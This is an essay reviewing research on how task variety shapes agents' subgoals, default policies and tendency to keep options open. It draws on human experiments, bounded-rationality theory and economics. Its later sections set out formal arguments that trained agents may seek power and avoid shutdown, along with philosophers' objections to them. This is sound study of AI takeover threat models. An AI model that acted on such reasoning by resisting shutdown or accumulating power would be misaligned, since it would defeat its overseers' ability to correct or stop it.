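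The researchers then removed station 10, so that the route through station 7 took four steps and the route through station 5 still took five. After training that encouraged the same clusters, 53 of 78 people set off on the longer route, significantly more than in a group trained on random trips. Everyone received a fixed fee however long they took, so the detour lost them time but no money. People whose training encouraged more suitable clusters didn't do significantly better than those trained on random trips.

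Tomov and colleagues trained another 127 people in two stages to test a simpler explanation, that people had learned to associate stations 5 and 6 because they had often travelled between them. The trips in the first stage encouraged people to cluster the stations so that the route through station 7 crossed fewer boundaries, but stations 6 and 7 occurred together no more often than 5 and 6. People gradually began to favour station 7. The second stage used the original clusters, and the preference reversed.

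The tasks people practise can therefore change how they divide up a map, and can even make some new trips longer. This supports the idea that the distribution of tasks shapes the steps people plan with, but it doesn't specifically support the idea that they choose those steps to reduce planning. Tomov and colleagues explain the clusters as guesses about hidden structure in the environment, and they did not measure how much planning the clusters saved. They also compared different sets of trips rather than few kinds of trip with many, so the experiments don't show the effect of variety alone.

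### Old solutions for new goals

People can carry over whole solutions as well as subgoals. In *Neural evidence that humans reuse strategies to solve new tasks*, Hall-McMaster, Tomov and colleagues (2025) scanned the brains of 38 people as they collected gems in four cities. Each city held fixed numbers of triangular, square and circular gems, and people had to learn these numbers by visiting. Every trial began with a list of prices for the three shapes, some of them negative. The profit from a city was the sum of each shape's price times its number of gems.

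Suppose Sydney holds 120 triangular, 50 square and 110 circular gems. At prices of 1, −1 and 0, choosing it earns 120 − 50 = 70, more than any other city. Under the training prices, the best choice was always one of two cities, in this example Sydney or Tokyo. The researchers then introduced four new price lists that always made one of the other two cities best, and stopped telling people how much they had earned.

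| New prices (triangle, square, circle) | Sydney | Tokyo | London | New York |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, −1, −1 | 80 | −100 | −90 | 90 |
| −1, 1, 1 | 40 | 160 | 180 | 50 |
| 1, −1, 1 | 180 | −120 | 200 | 30 |
| 1, 1, −1 | 60 | 240 | −20 | 250 |

A person who calculates the profit for all four cities earns 180 per trial on average. Someone who considers only Sydney and Tokyo, and picks the more profitable one at the new prices, earns 165 with half as many calculations. Computer scientists call the second method generalized policy improvement. The agent stores the results of each old solution, evaluates them by the new task's standards, and picks the best solution.

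People went back to one of the two old cities on 69% of the new trials, compared with 50% for random choice. When they did, they picked the better one 93% of the time. They earned an average of 147 per trial, compared with 77 for random choice. But half the participants followed the method's predictions only partly, and under one price list people were evenly split between the old solution and the best one. Hall-McMaster and colleagues report that an earlier behavioural study by Tomov, Schulz and Gershman (2021) also found that people tend to reuse old solutions on new tasks. A minority in that study seemed instead to choose based on how similar the new task was to earlier ones.

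Hall-McMaster and colleagues' results are evidence against the idea that people simply came to like one city. Someone who had come to value visiting Sydney would also go there under the last price list, where it earns 180 less than Tokyo. The results also rule out a habit of repeating choices from earlier tasks without checking the prices.

The reason people neglected London and New York is less clear. They may have grown attached to the pair of cities that had paid off, or they may not have remembered the others well enough to consider them. Memory seems the likelier explanation, since people who were worse at recalling the gems in the neglected cities reused old solutions more (rank correlation 0.49). But the better old city earned at most 20 less than the best one, so the experiment can't show how much people would have given up to stay with it.

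### When is a subgoal valued for itself?

In the planning-cost account, a subgoal has no value of its own. When the planner on the row of five has to go from B to A, it goes straight there, even though it keeps C as a subgoal for other trips. C also gets no value in this account for the options it leaves open, although waiting in the middle might be useful to a planner that doesn't know its next trip.

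A planner that values C for itself would sometimes take a longer route to visit it. Going from B to A by way of C takes three steps instead of one. If being at C is worth b steps to the planner, it makes the detour when b is greater than 2. An experimenter can estimate b by varying the length of the detour, but must first remove the other reasons for going to C. The simplest way is to show the planner the shortest route before it chooses, so that a planner that uses C only to save planning effort has no reason to go there.

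An outdated subgoal can look like a preference. Suppose the planner kept C when all ten trips were equally common, but now every trip is between A and C. Switching to B would save 2 units of planning per trip. If working out which subgoal to keep takes 100 units, the planner needs 50 trips to make up for them, and it should keep C if it expects fewer. More practice or higher stakes should make such a planner switch to B, whereas a preference for C would remain.

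The human studies measure which steps and solutions people use, but not whether people value those steps for their own sake. People on the nine-station loop took a route one step longer than necessary, but nobody had shown them the shorter one, so the detour may have been a by-product of planning by clusters. The preference between routes reversed when the training trips changed, as it should if the clusters were only a means to an end. Correa and colleagues asked people which places they would plan through, and the answers don't show whether people would go to those places for no further purpose.

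In one experiment, mice learned to move an object to a reward zone, and many first moved it to a particular corner. Of the recorded neurons that responded to location, 39.3% favoured the part of the arena with that corner, compared with 28.8% expected by chance. *Representation learning in the artificial and biological neural networks underlying sensorimotor integration*, which reports the experiment, treats this as a sign that the brain assigns the corner an internal value. The neurons might equally mark a place that the mouse needs to keep track of, and the result doesn't show whether a mouse would still go to the corner if the reward no longer depended on it.

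A subgoal is more likely to become valued for itself if the agent receives a reward for reaching it. Singh and colleagues' agents received a reward for opening boxes, and their learning rule treated it just like the reward for eating. If the boxes permanently stopped containing food, those agents would still earn reward by opening them. A planner that only uses C in its calculations would drop C once it recalculated and found that C no longer saved effort.

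## What does a limited agent do by default across its tasks?

An agent with many tasks has to adjust its behaviour to each one, which takes effort even without planning. Liu, Gershman and Bari (2025), in *Quantifying the Cost of Context Sensitivity in Decision-Making*, give the example of a doctor who could tailor every prescription to the patient. Many doctors instead prescribe something that works reasonably well for most people, though it may be the best treatment for none of them. That prescription is part of the doctor's default policy, which is what an agent tends to do before it considers which task it faces. Information-theoretic bounded rationality is a theory of when such compromises are worthwhile.

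### The cost of departing from a default

Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, treat a decision as a change from a default p₀(a) to a new set of action probabilities p(a). They assume that the cost of a change depends only on probabilities, that the costs of successive steps add up, and that making an unlikely event happen costs more than making a likely one happen. Only one kind of formula fits these assumptions: bringing about an event of probability p costs −(1/β) ln p. The agent then maximizes

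Σ p(a) U(a) − (1/β) Σ p(a) ln [p(a)/p₀(a)]

The first sum is expected utility. The second measures how far the agent has moved from its default, and a small β makes each departure expensive. The solution is

p(a) = p₀(a) e^(βU(a)) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the default picks A and B equally often, A pays 1 and B pays 0. With β = 1, the agent picks A with probability e/(e + 1), or 73%. As β approaches zero it keeps to its default, and as β grows without limit it always picks A.

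*Bounded Rationality, Abstraction, and Hierarchical Decision-Making* (Genewein, Leibfried and colleagues, 2015) gives a more concrete interpretation, in which the agent draws candidate actions from its default and rejects them until one is good enough. If the right action comes up in 1% of draws, an agent that always ends up with that action needs at least 100 draws on average.

An agent with several tasks can reduce these costs by choosing its default well. In *Abstraction in decision-makers with limited information processing capabilities*, Genewein and Braun (2013) show that the best default is the agent's average behaviour over all its tasks:

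p₀(a) = Σ p(t) p(a|t)

Here p(t) is how often task t occurs and p(a|t) is what the agent does in it. With any other default, the agent pays an extra cost for the gap between that default and its average behaviour. With the best default, it maximizes

expected utility − (1/β) × I(task; action)

where I is the mutual information between task and action, meaning how much an observer could learn about the task from the agent's choice. It is zero if the agent acts the same way in every task. If two tasks are equally common and the agent always responds to them differently, it is 1 bit, or 0.69 of the natural units (nats) that these formulas use.

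### An action that is best in no task

Genewein and Braun illustrate the theory with two equally likely tasks. Leaving out a fourth action that never pays more than the others, the payoffs are:

| Action | First task | Second task |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 1 |
| K | 0.7 | 0.7 |

A specialist in the first task never picks K. It has only one task, so its average behaviour is its behaviour in that task, and it can pick A every time without using any information.

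A generalist could always pick K, which earns 0.7 and also needs no information. Or it could start from an even default between A and B and lean toward whichever suits the current task. The best it can do that way, after paying for information, is (1/β) ln [(e^β + 1)/2]. K is therefore better when

2e^(0.7β) > e^β + 1

The two sides are equal at β ≈ 1.8, where both are about 7.05.

| β | Payoff from A and B | Cost of information | Net value of A and B | Net value of K |
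|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.11 | 0.62 | 0.70 |
| 1.8 | 0.86 | 0.16 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.17 | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.07 | 0.93 | 0.70 |

Mixing the two strategies doesn't help. If the default gives K a weight of q, the net value is (1/β) ln [q e^(0.7β) + (1 − q)(e^β + 1)/2], which always lies between the values of the pure strategies. The generalist therefore always picks K when β is below 1.8 and never picks it when β is higher. As β passes 1.8, the generalist's average payoff jumps from 0.70 to 0.86.

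So the agent tends to pick K only when it faces a broad range of tasks and its limit is tight. To see how these two conditions trade off, suppose there are N equally likely tasks, each with its own action that yields 1 on that task and 0 on the others, while K still yields 0.7 on every task. The agent gives up K when e^β + N − 1 exceeds N e^(0.7β).

| Number of tasks | Agent picks K when β is below |
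|---|---|
| 1 | Never picks K |
| 2 | 1.8 |
| 10 | 7.7 |
| 100 | 15.4 |

Each further tenfold increase in the number of tasks raises the switching point by about 7.7. An agent whose capacity and range of tasks grow together might therefore never switch away from its compromise.

This depends on K being useful in every new task and on how often each task occurs. If the first of the two original tasks made up 80% of cases, an agent with a very tight limit would pick A in both tasks, because A would earn 0.8 on average.

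### What changes as capacity grows

When some compromises are broader than others, the theory predicts that an agent will abandon them in stages as its capacity grows. Genewein and colleagues imagine a shop's recommender system that sees what a customer has bought and suggests something else. The ideal suggestion, such as cream for someone buying strawberries, is worth 3. The best-selling item in the same category is worth 2.2, and the best-selling item in a broader group of categories is worth 1.6. With very little capacity, the system treats all customers alike. As β rises, its suggestions become more specific, with sharp transitions along the way. At β = 1.3, it recommends the category's best-seller for most purchases.

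Limiting an agent's actions can also change what is worth perceiving. In another of their simulations, a predator meets small, medium and large animals. The large ones are dangerous, and each small one is best hunted in its own way. When the predator can easily vary its responses, its best perceptual system tells the small animals apart. When varying them becomes harder, the best system groups small and medium animals together as prey and distinguishes them only from the dangerous ones.

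*Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion* (2026) applies the same trade-off to planning problems, including a taxi task and one in which the agent must get a key before it can open a door. Raising β made the simplified versions of these problems more accurate and left more situations and actions distinct.

### Do people fall back on a default?

Psychologists call the same theory policy compression. They use the term policy complexity for the amount of information a person's actions carry about the situation. Lai and Gershman (2024) tested the theory on 200 people in *Human decision making balances reward maximization and policy compression*. On each trial a person saw one of three images, pressed one of three keys, and learned whether the choice had earned a reward.

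In one task, two images each had two keys that always earned a reward, and one of those keys also earned a reward for the third image. A learner that treats each image separately should use both rewarded keys equally often, but people preferred the shared one. The effect was modest, about a third of a standard deviation for each image. In another task, one image appeared three times as often as each of the others. When people made a mistake on a rarer image, they tended to press the common image's key, although the other wrong key was just as likely to earn a reward. This effect was smaller, at 0.25 and 0.15 standard deviations.

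In the third task, two images shared a best key, and people had either one or two seconds to respond. With one second, they pressed the shared key more often (by 0.32 standard deviations) for the third image, where it was only second best, and they earned less overall. This is better evidence of a default that lowers earnings, since preferring a shared key that always pays doesn't lower them. But the shared key was still the best choice for two images, and none of the three tasks had an option like K, which is second best everywhere.

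Lai and Gershman also reanalysed data from 40 people who had learned different numbers of images. The bias toward commonly used keys appeared at every number of images and grew slightly, though unevenly, as the number increased. This roughly fits the prediction that a limited agent relies more on its default when it faces more situations.

People differ in how much they simplify. Gershman and Lai (2021) found that patients with schizophrenia used less complex policies on average than healthy people. Both groups earned less than the theoretical maximum for their level of complexity, so a limit on information can't explain all their mistakes. Most people in the 2024 study also fell short of this maximum. Lai and Gershman suggest that other habits, such as repeating a recent movement, may contribute.

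### Is the cost right?

The A, B, K calculation applies the same penalty to every unit of information. Liu and colleagues tested this assumption in four experiments in which people learned which key to press for each image. They fitted three models to how much complexity people used: one with no penalty for mental effort, one with a constant penalty per bit, and one in which the penalty could rise with each additional bit. Higher model scores mean better predictions.

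| What varied | People | No cost | Constant price | Rising price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause between trials | 97 | −403.7 | 133.9 | 161.8 |
| 2, 4 or 6 images | 99 | −417.6 | −141.6 | −104.8 |
| 2, 6 or 7 images | 153 | −862.0 | −256.3 | −222.4 |
| Size of reward | 119 | −520.4 | −276.1 | −149.3 |

The rising price did better in every comparison. The last row is the weakest evidence, because in its low-reward condition the larger reward was 0.025 cents and the smaller one was 0.024 cents. A person who cared only about money should have made no effort, but people did make an effort. Explaining this required assuming that people also valued being correct, and that value was set at 75% of the high reward.

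The prediction for K changes if each additional nat of information carries a larger penalty than the last. Suppose the penalty for using I nats is 0.4I + 0.5I². The generalist then does best by picking K about 46% of the time and leaning toward A or B on the rest, for a net value of 0.712, compared with at most 0.707 if it never picks K and 0.700 if it always does. The sudden switch becomes gradual, so the absence of a jump in an experiment would not show that the agent's limit had no effect.

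Garrido-Pérez, Simoens and colleagues (2026), in *Including the Cost of Irreducible Uncertainty in the Policy Compression Framework*, object to the formula for another reason. It penalizes neither an agent that picks at random in every task nor one that always picks K, because neither agent's choices reveal anything about the task. But people respond more slowly when they are torn between actions. Garrido-Pérez and colleagues therefore add a penalty, with a weight η between 0 and 1, for any uncertainty about which action the agent will take once it knows its task. This favours always picking K, which leaves no such uncertainty. With η = 0.5, the switching point in the two-task example rises from 1.8 to about 2.3. They have not yet fitted the new formula to any data.

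The theory also assumes that people never seek complexity for its own sake. Lai and Gershman acknowledge evidence that people sometimes do, as in games without an explicit reward.

### Training with a shared default

Machine-learning researchers have deliberately built shared defaults into agents. *Distral* (Teh, Bapst and colleagues, 2017) trains a separate policy for each task along with one shared policy. Each task policy loses reward when it departs from the shared one, and the shared policy learns to match the average of the task policies. This is close to Genewein and Braun's solution, except that the default can depend on where the agent is, so an agent could have one default in a corridor and another in front of a door.

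With only one task, the shared policy can copy the task policy exactly, so the penalty falls to zero, as it does for the specialist that always picks A. With several tasks, a default can form too early. If one task is easy and the agent solves it first, the shared policy may copy that solution, and the agent may then explore too little to find any reward in the harder tasks. Teh and colleagues added a bonus for varied behaviour to prevent this.

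One study compared four versions of a method that trains agents with a shared policy against three versions of A3C, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, on three sets of tasks in a first-person 3D world. The agents with a shared policy learned faster, reached higher final scores and were less sensitive to the training settings. These experiments compared ways of training on many tasks, so they can't show how an agent's default changes as its range of tasks widens.

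Moskovitz and colleagues, in *A Unified Theory of Dual-Process Control* (2022), also charge for the default itself. Their agent maximizes

expected reward − λ [L(π₀) + L(π|π₀)]

where L(π₀) is the length of a description of the default and L(π|π₀) is the extra length needed to describe the agent's actual behaviour. Two identical recurrent networks receive the same observations. The first proposes action probabilities, and the second adjusts them before the agent acts. Moskovitz and colleagues argue that this compression helps the agent generalize. Because a complicated default is now expensive, even a specialist has a reason to keep its default simple.

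Penalizing an agent for the information it uses can also give it preferences about its surroundings. According to *Robust Predictable Control* (2021), an agent trained to use few bits prefers states in which it can easily predict what will happen next, and avoids risky behaviour that would take more bits. An observer might mistake this saving of information for a learned concern for safety.

In all three methods, researchers wrote the penalty into the training objective. The results show how the penalty affects an agent, but not whether networks trained without it behave as if it applied to them. There is reason to doubt that they would in a case as simple as A, B and K, because a network with a clear signal of its task can map one signal to A and the other to B, and running it takes no more computation than running a network that always produces K. The theory also doesn't give the value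 of β for a network of a given size.

An ordinary network could still pick K if the signal were unreliable. If the signal is right 65% of the time, following it earns 0.65, while K earns 0.70. Genewein and Braun list noisy signals and small samples among the possible causes of an information limit. More computing power would not remove such a limit, but a clearer signal would. An experimenter who finds a network picking K should therefore improve the signal before concluding that the network is too small.

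### Is a default a goal?

K in the example is an action, and always picking it is closer to a habit than to steering toward an outcome. A default that depends on the situation can look more like a goal. For example, if most errands require a key, an agent that uses one policy for all its errands might head for the key from anywhere in the building.

Suppose one agent always picks K because its information processing is limited (β = 1), and another has no such limit but gets an extra 0.4 from K for its own sake. The second agent values K at 1.1 and the right specialist action at 1, so it always picks K too. If the payoffs double, both agents drop K, so this change doesn't distinguish them. Doubling has the same effect on the first agent as raising β to 2, and the second now values K at 1.8 and the right specialist action at 2.

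Narrowing the tasks does distinguish the two agents. If the experimenter restores the original payoffs and gives both agents only the first task, with enough time and exploration to relearn, the first agent's default shifts to A while the second agent keeps picking K. The agents need time to relearn because an outdated default, like an outdated subgoal, can look like a preference if the test comes too soon.

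The distinction is less clear when the default enters the agent's reward. In Distral, the penalty acts like an added reward for doing what the shared policy would do. Suppose the penalty's weight is 0.1 and the shared policy takes the usual action 90% of the time and the alternative 10%. Apart from any task reward, the usual action then earns 0.1 × ln 9, or about 0.22, more than the alternative. Like the simulated bird's reward for novelty, this incentive would remain if the designer enlarged the network but kept the penalty.

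Something similar may happen in animals. *Policy complexity suppresses dopamine responses* examines whether the prediction errors that drive learning in the brain include a penalty for complexity, and finds that mice have weaker dopamine responses to reward when they follow more complex policies. If that penalty shapes what an animal learns, a limit on information could affect what the animal comes to prefer as well as what it does when short of time.

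## Does training on many goals teach an agent to keep its options open?

An agent often has to move before it knows what its next task will be. Suppose the errand robot comes to a fork where the left corridor leads to one room and the right corridor leads to a hall with three. Whichever corridor it enters, the door locks behind it. On every errand the four rooms have new values, each equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, and the robot earns the value of the room where it ends up.

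If the robot finds out the values only after it has passed the fork, going left earns 0.5 on average. Going right lets it choose the best of three rooms, which earns 0.75 on average, so a well-trained robot always goes right. If it finds out the values before the fork, it goes to the best of the four rooms, which is on the right three times out of four. A specialist whose errand never changes goes to its one valuable room, whichever side that is on.

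| Training | First move | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| One goal, always in the left room | Always left | Value of that room |
| Many goals, known before the fork | Right on 75% of errands | 0.80 |
| Many goals, revealed after the fork | Always right | 0.75 |

Going right in the last row is an instrumental tendency that depends on how often each errand occurs, as well as on how many kinds there are. Suppose each errand makes only one room valuable, and the left room is the valuable one with probability p. A robot that must choose a direction before learning its errand succeeds with probability p if it goes left and 1 − p if it goes right. It should go left whenever p is above one half, even if the hall on the right has a hundred rooms.

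### Average value over many goals

The same calculation appears in a formal theory of power. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. Their measure, which they write in capitals, is

POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × 𝔼_R [V*_R(s) − R(s)]

Here s is the agent's current state, γ is its discount factor, and R is a reward function drawn from some distribution. V*_R(s) is the total discounted reward an optimal agent would collect from s onward, and 𝔼_R averages over reward functions. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent is already in s and can't change that. The factor in front converts the total into reward per step. If the robot stays in its chosen room and earns the room's value at every step, the hall has a POWER of 0.75 and the left corridor has 0.5.

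Now suppose that training gives the agent its reward function when it arrives at s. If the agent acts optimally from then on, it can expect to earn

𝔼_R [V*_R(s)] = 𝔼_R [R(s)] + γ/(1 − γ) × POWER(s)

When the places an agent could go next are equally rewarding in themselves, training on goals that arrive late ranks them in the same order as POWER. With γ = 0.9 and an average reward of 0.5 for being in either corridor, the hall is worth 0.5 + 9 × 0.75 = 7.25 and the left corridor 0.5 + 9 × 0.5 = 5. In practice the ranking matches POWER only approximately, because places differ in their own rewards and trained agents don't act optimally afterwards.

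The locked doors also matter, because a robot that could easily walk back from the left corridor would have almost no reason to prefer the right. Turner and colleagues prove that if an agent can move between two states in one step, in either direction, the POWER of the two states differs by at most 1 − γ times the range of possible rewards. For rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, the difference is at most 0.01. Training should therefore teach an agent to keep its options open mainly where moves are hard to undo.

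Going to a state with higher POWER also isn't necessarily optimal for most goals. In one small environment, Turner and colleagues compare a state with a POWER of 3/4 to another with 2/3. Moving toward the first is optimal for only a third of reward functions, and moving toward the second for two thirds. POWER is an average over goals, so large gains under a minority of them can raise it. An agent that didn't yet know its goal would always go to the more powerful state, even though it would usually skip that state if it knew its goal.

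### The value of a larger menu

Economists studied this kind of choice much earlier. Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, considers people who first choose a menu and later choose one item from it. Someone has a preference for flexibility if they consider every menu at least as good as any smaller menu contained in it. In the notation of the economist Sadowski, Kreps shows that the value of a menu A can then take the form

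V(A) = Σ π(s) · max over x in A of u_s(x)

where s is now a possible future taste, π(s) is its weight, and u_s(x) is how much someone with that taste would like item x. Suppose a diner is equally likely to want fish or steak tomorrow, and getting the right one is worth 1. A restaurant that serves only fish is worth 0.5, one that serves only steak is worth 0.5, and one that serves both is worth 1. If we replace tastes with reward functions and menus with the outcomes an agent can reach, this is the average that POWER measures, apart from the discounting.

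Kreps's theorem lets an observer infer tastes from choices. A diner who knows they will want fish has no reason to prefer the larger menu to the fish menu, so a strict preference for the larger menu over both smaller ones is a sign of uncertainty. Likewise, an observer who sees the errand robot choose the hall can conclude that it behaves as if its goal might change, but not that it values options for their own sake.

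*Scrutiny and Conservatism* (2026) distinguishes between wanting flexibility because your tastes are uncertain and wanting it because you expect to learn something about the world before choosing. The first reason corresponds to variety in goals, and the second to variety in environments. Suppose the coin robot comes to the same fork, and the coin is equally likely to be in any of the four rooms. Going right lets it find the coin 75% of the time, compared with 25% for going left. The robot has only ever had one goal, but it learns to go right because it has to pick a direction before it knows where the coin is. An agent can therefore learn to keep its options open without being trained on many goals.

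Larger menus can also be worse. *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 2001) extends Kreps's model to people who sometimes prefer to commit themselves, as a dieter might by choosing a restaurant without desserts. Similarly, Metoyer's agents solved far fewer tasks when they had the option of resetting their own needs.

### How many options a limited agent wants

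An extra option never leaves an agent worse off if examining options doesn't reduce its payoff. If each option's value is drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1, the best of n options is worth n/(n + 1) on average, so the nth option adds 1/(n(n + 1)). Suppose examining each option reduces the payoff by 0.02. The sixth option is still worth examining because it adds 1/42, or about 0.024. The seventh adds only 1/56, or about 0.018, so an agent that decides in advance how many options to examine stops at six.

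An agent can do better by examining options one at a time and stopping when it finds one that is good enough, as Simon's house seller does. With these numbers, the best rule is to accept the first value of at least 0.8, or the highest value if none reaches 0.8.

| Options available | Value of the best | Net value, examining all | Net value, stopping at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
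| 3 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| 6 | 0.86 | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| 20 | 0.95 | 0.55 | 0.80 |

An agent that has to examine every option does worse with twenty than with three, while one that can stop early never loses from having more options but gains almost nothing beyond ten. Either way, a limited agent has little reason to seek a very large number of options. *Complex Menus in Discriminatory Pricing* (2026) models buyers in a similar position, who don't yet know exactly what they want. Inspecting a menu takes mental effort that depends on the menu's size, and buyers do it only if they expect the gain to outweigh the effort.

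Options that an agent can't find don't help it either. Turner and colleagues describe an environment with an astronomically large number of possible actions. On the first side, half the actions lead to one outcome and half to another. The second side has three outcomes, but two of them each require a single particular action that the agent will almost certainly never discover. If outcome values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the first side is worth 0.67 on average to both an optimal agent and a realistic one. The second side is worth 0.75 to the optimal agent, which gets the best of the three outcomes, but 0.5 to the realistic agent, which gets only the obvious one. Turner and colleagues therefore also define POWER relative to what an agent knows how to do, so an agent can gain power by learning even if it stays in the same state.

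Limits can also make an agent keep options open when it has no need to. A robot that knows its goal before the fork earns 0.80 if it uses that knowledge and 0.75 if it always goes right. If taking the goal into account at the fork carries a penalty of more than 0.05, the robot does better to go right every time. With ten rooms on the right instead of three, the gap between the two strategies is less than 0.01. Going right then works like the compromise action K in the theory of default policies. A broadly trained agent could pick up this habit even if every task came with clear instructions from the start.

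### From optimal agents to trained ones

The fork example spreads values evenly, but real goals may not. Turner and colleagues therefore count the results of shuffling a given set of rewards among the outcomes. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) extends this method to agents that aren't optimal.

A simplified version of the video game Pac-Man illustrates how varied goals can favor keeping options open. The player can go left and die at once, or go right and reach either a cherry or an apple. Suppose the three outcomes have utilities of 10, 5 and 0 in some order. Death has the highest utility in two of the six possible orders, so a player that maximizes utility dies in two cases and survives in four. For any order that leads to death, swapping death's utility with the cherry's or the apple's gives an order that leads to survival.

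Turner and Tadepalli call a decision procedure retargetable if changes to its settings can redirect its choices in this way. If n different changes always redirect it from one set of outcomes to another, and never produce the same settings twice, then at least n times as many settings lead to the second set as to the first. The procedure doesn't have to maximize anything. For example, a player that receives a number from 1 to 6 and dies only on a 1 is retargetable, but one that dies whatever its settings are is not.

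For a trained agent, a setting might be the reward function used in training. Turner and Tadepalli expect more powerful training methods to be more retargetable, because a method that can train an agent to reach many different outcomes responds to changes in reward. But their theorem counts every shuffled setting equally, while designers choose a few settings for particular purposes.

A generalist that takes instructions is also retargetable after training, and the theorem is less worrying in this case. Most instructions to the errand robot may require it to stay switched on, but a robot whose only goal is to follow its current instruction would switch itself off if told to. Avoiding shutdown becomes a problem if training has given the robot a goal that persists across instructions.

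### Goals that fit the training

In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) call the goals an agent might have learned its training-compatible goal set. This set contains all the reward functions for which the agent's behaviour was optimal in every situation it met during training. In the video game CoinRun, for example, the coin is always at the end of the level during training, so the set includes both rewards for reaching the coin and rewards for reaching the end.

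The trained agent then faces a new situation where it can shut down or carry on. Rewards for states the agent has never visited can't have affected its training, so shuffling those rewards among themselves always gives another goal compatible with that training. If a goal makes shutdown optimal, we can swap the shutdown reward with the reward for another new state that the agent could keep revisiting. The agent would collect the shutdown reward only once but could collect the other repeatedly, so the swapped goal makes it carry on. If there are n such states, at least n/(n + 1) of the goals favour avoiding shutdown, which is at least 90% for nine states.

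The number of states that count depends on how far ahead the agent looks. Suppose the agent reaches a state on its tenth step and then stays there. With a discount factor of 0.8, its visits to that state are worth 0.8⁹/(1 − 0.8), or about 0.67 of one immediate visit, so the swap may not change its choice. With a discount factor of 0.9, they are worth about 3.9 immediate visits, and the swap changes its choice.

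Krakovna and Kramar make several strong assumptions. They assume that the agent learns a goal, that every goal in the set is equally likely, that no reward is negative, and that the agent can't get from the new situation back to any state it knew in training. The sign of the rewards matters a great deal because if they were all negative, the agent would receive a negative reward at every step until it shut down and only one more for shutting down, so a patient agent would usually shut down.

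Broad training should weaken this argument. An agent trained in hundreds of mazes has visited more states, which leaves fewer unseen states to shuffle. It is also less likely to reach a state from which it can't return to familiar ones. Training on many goals could therefore make an agent more likely to keep its options open within its tasks, while making an unintended goal less likely to remain after training.

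### What would help and what an agent will pursue

Philosophers have debated these results as part of a larger argument about instrumental convergence. In 2012 Nick Bostrom proposed that some means, such as survival and resources, would help with so many final goals that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that Bostrom's statement conflates what would help an agent with what it will do. Money would help with many of Thorstad's goals, but Thorstad would not rob a bank even with no risk of getting caught, because Thorstad also cares about other people's welfare and the rule of law. Thorstad argues that showing that power-seeking AI threatens humanity also requires showing that many agents would pursue power far enough to disempower humanity permanently.

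In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow makes a similar distinction between what would be useful to have and what is worth pursuing. Being a billionaire would help Gallow, but trying to become one would take too much time and might fail. Gallow adds that having more options requires more deliberation and can provoke resentment, so wanting fewer isn't irrational.

If a robot's goal arrives late, going right at the fork is worth 0.25 more than going left, so the robot should give up at most 0.25 to keep its options open. If the robot might break down in the right corridor and end up with nothing, it should accept at most a one-third chance of that. It should go left if the expected loss is more than 0.25, even though the hall has more POWER.

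Gallow then considers a superintelligent agent with random desires. In a one-off decision, the agent is equally likely to prefer either of any two acts. But Gallow finds that random desires favour acts that leave less to chance, acts that preserve the agent's current desires, and choices that lead to more choices later. For example, suppose an agent is offered a different prize each day for ten days, and the game ends when it takes one. The first prize is the one it likes best only one time in ten, so it will usually wait.

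An agent that prefers to have later choices can still risk its own survival. Gallow imagines a game in which the agent can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, which kills it one time in six and otherwise offers the same choice again. Most of the agent's possible plans begin with a round of roulette, so an agent with random desires is more likely to play. When a commenter argued online that most random goals would lead an agent to seek control early and use it later, Gallow was not confident about what would happen in the commenter's example.

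Gallow's claim about preserving desires is also in dispute. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. Training can discourage goal preservation too. If a robot often receives a new errand halfway through the old one, and only the new one earns reward, the robot loses reward by continuing with the old one.

Thorstad has two further objections to counting goals, the first of which concerns what counts as an option. Suppose designers replace the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave, where it does things like count sheep. By the counting argument, most goals would favour Dreamland. Thorstad argues that either designers have an easy fix, or a sophisticated agent would treat the dream states as more or less the same, in which case we learn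 little about shutdown by counting states.

For an agent trained on many goals, the training tasks determine which states count as different options. Dividing the left room into a thousand numbered tiles leaves the value of going left at 0.5 if every errand assigns all the tiles the same value. The tiles become a thousand options only if errands reward them differently. Surviving one round of roulette and surviving two are likewise separate options only if some of the agent's goals assign them different values.

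Thorstad also objects that an agent acts on the values it has, not on shuffled versions of them. Someone who values helping an old woman across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100 is not close to becoming a robber, even though swapping the two numbers would make them one. This is a good objection to inferring one agent's behaviour from a count of possible goals. It has less force in the case of the robot at the fork, because the shuffled values were its actual errands during training. But the robot learned only about corridors and rooms from those errands, and the calculation doesn't show that it would seek kinds of power it never used in training.

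### Which options count as power?

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) defends part of the convergence thesis with weaker assumptions about goals than Gallow's. Tarsney defines an agent as more powerful when it can bring about a wider range of lotteries (probability distributions over outcomes). If one situation offers every lottery that another does and more, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose the first. If the first extends the second's range in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose it. Survival and free information usually expand the range, since a surviving agent can still do nothing and an informed agent can ignore what it learns.

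Most real choices involve trade-offs, however, and Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of situations in a way that predicts what agents with unknown goals will choose. With four outcomes, suppose one situation lets the agent rule out an outcome and then get one of the other three at random. The other situation lets it raise one outcome's probability to a half, with the rest at a sixth each. Which is better depends on whether the agent is easy or hard to please:

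| Agent's goal | Rule out one outcome | Make one outcome likelier |
|---|---|---|
| Three outcomes are worth 1, one is worth 0 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| One outcome is worth 1, three are worth 0 | 0.33 | 0.50 |

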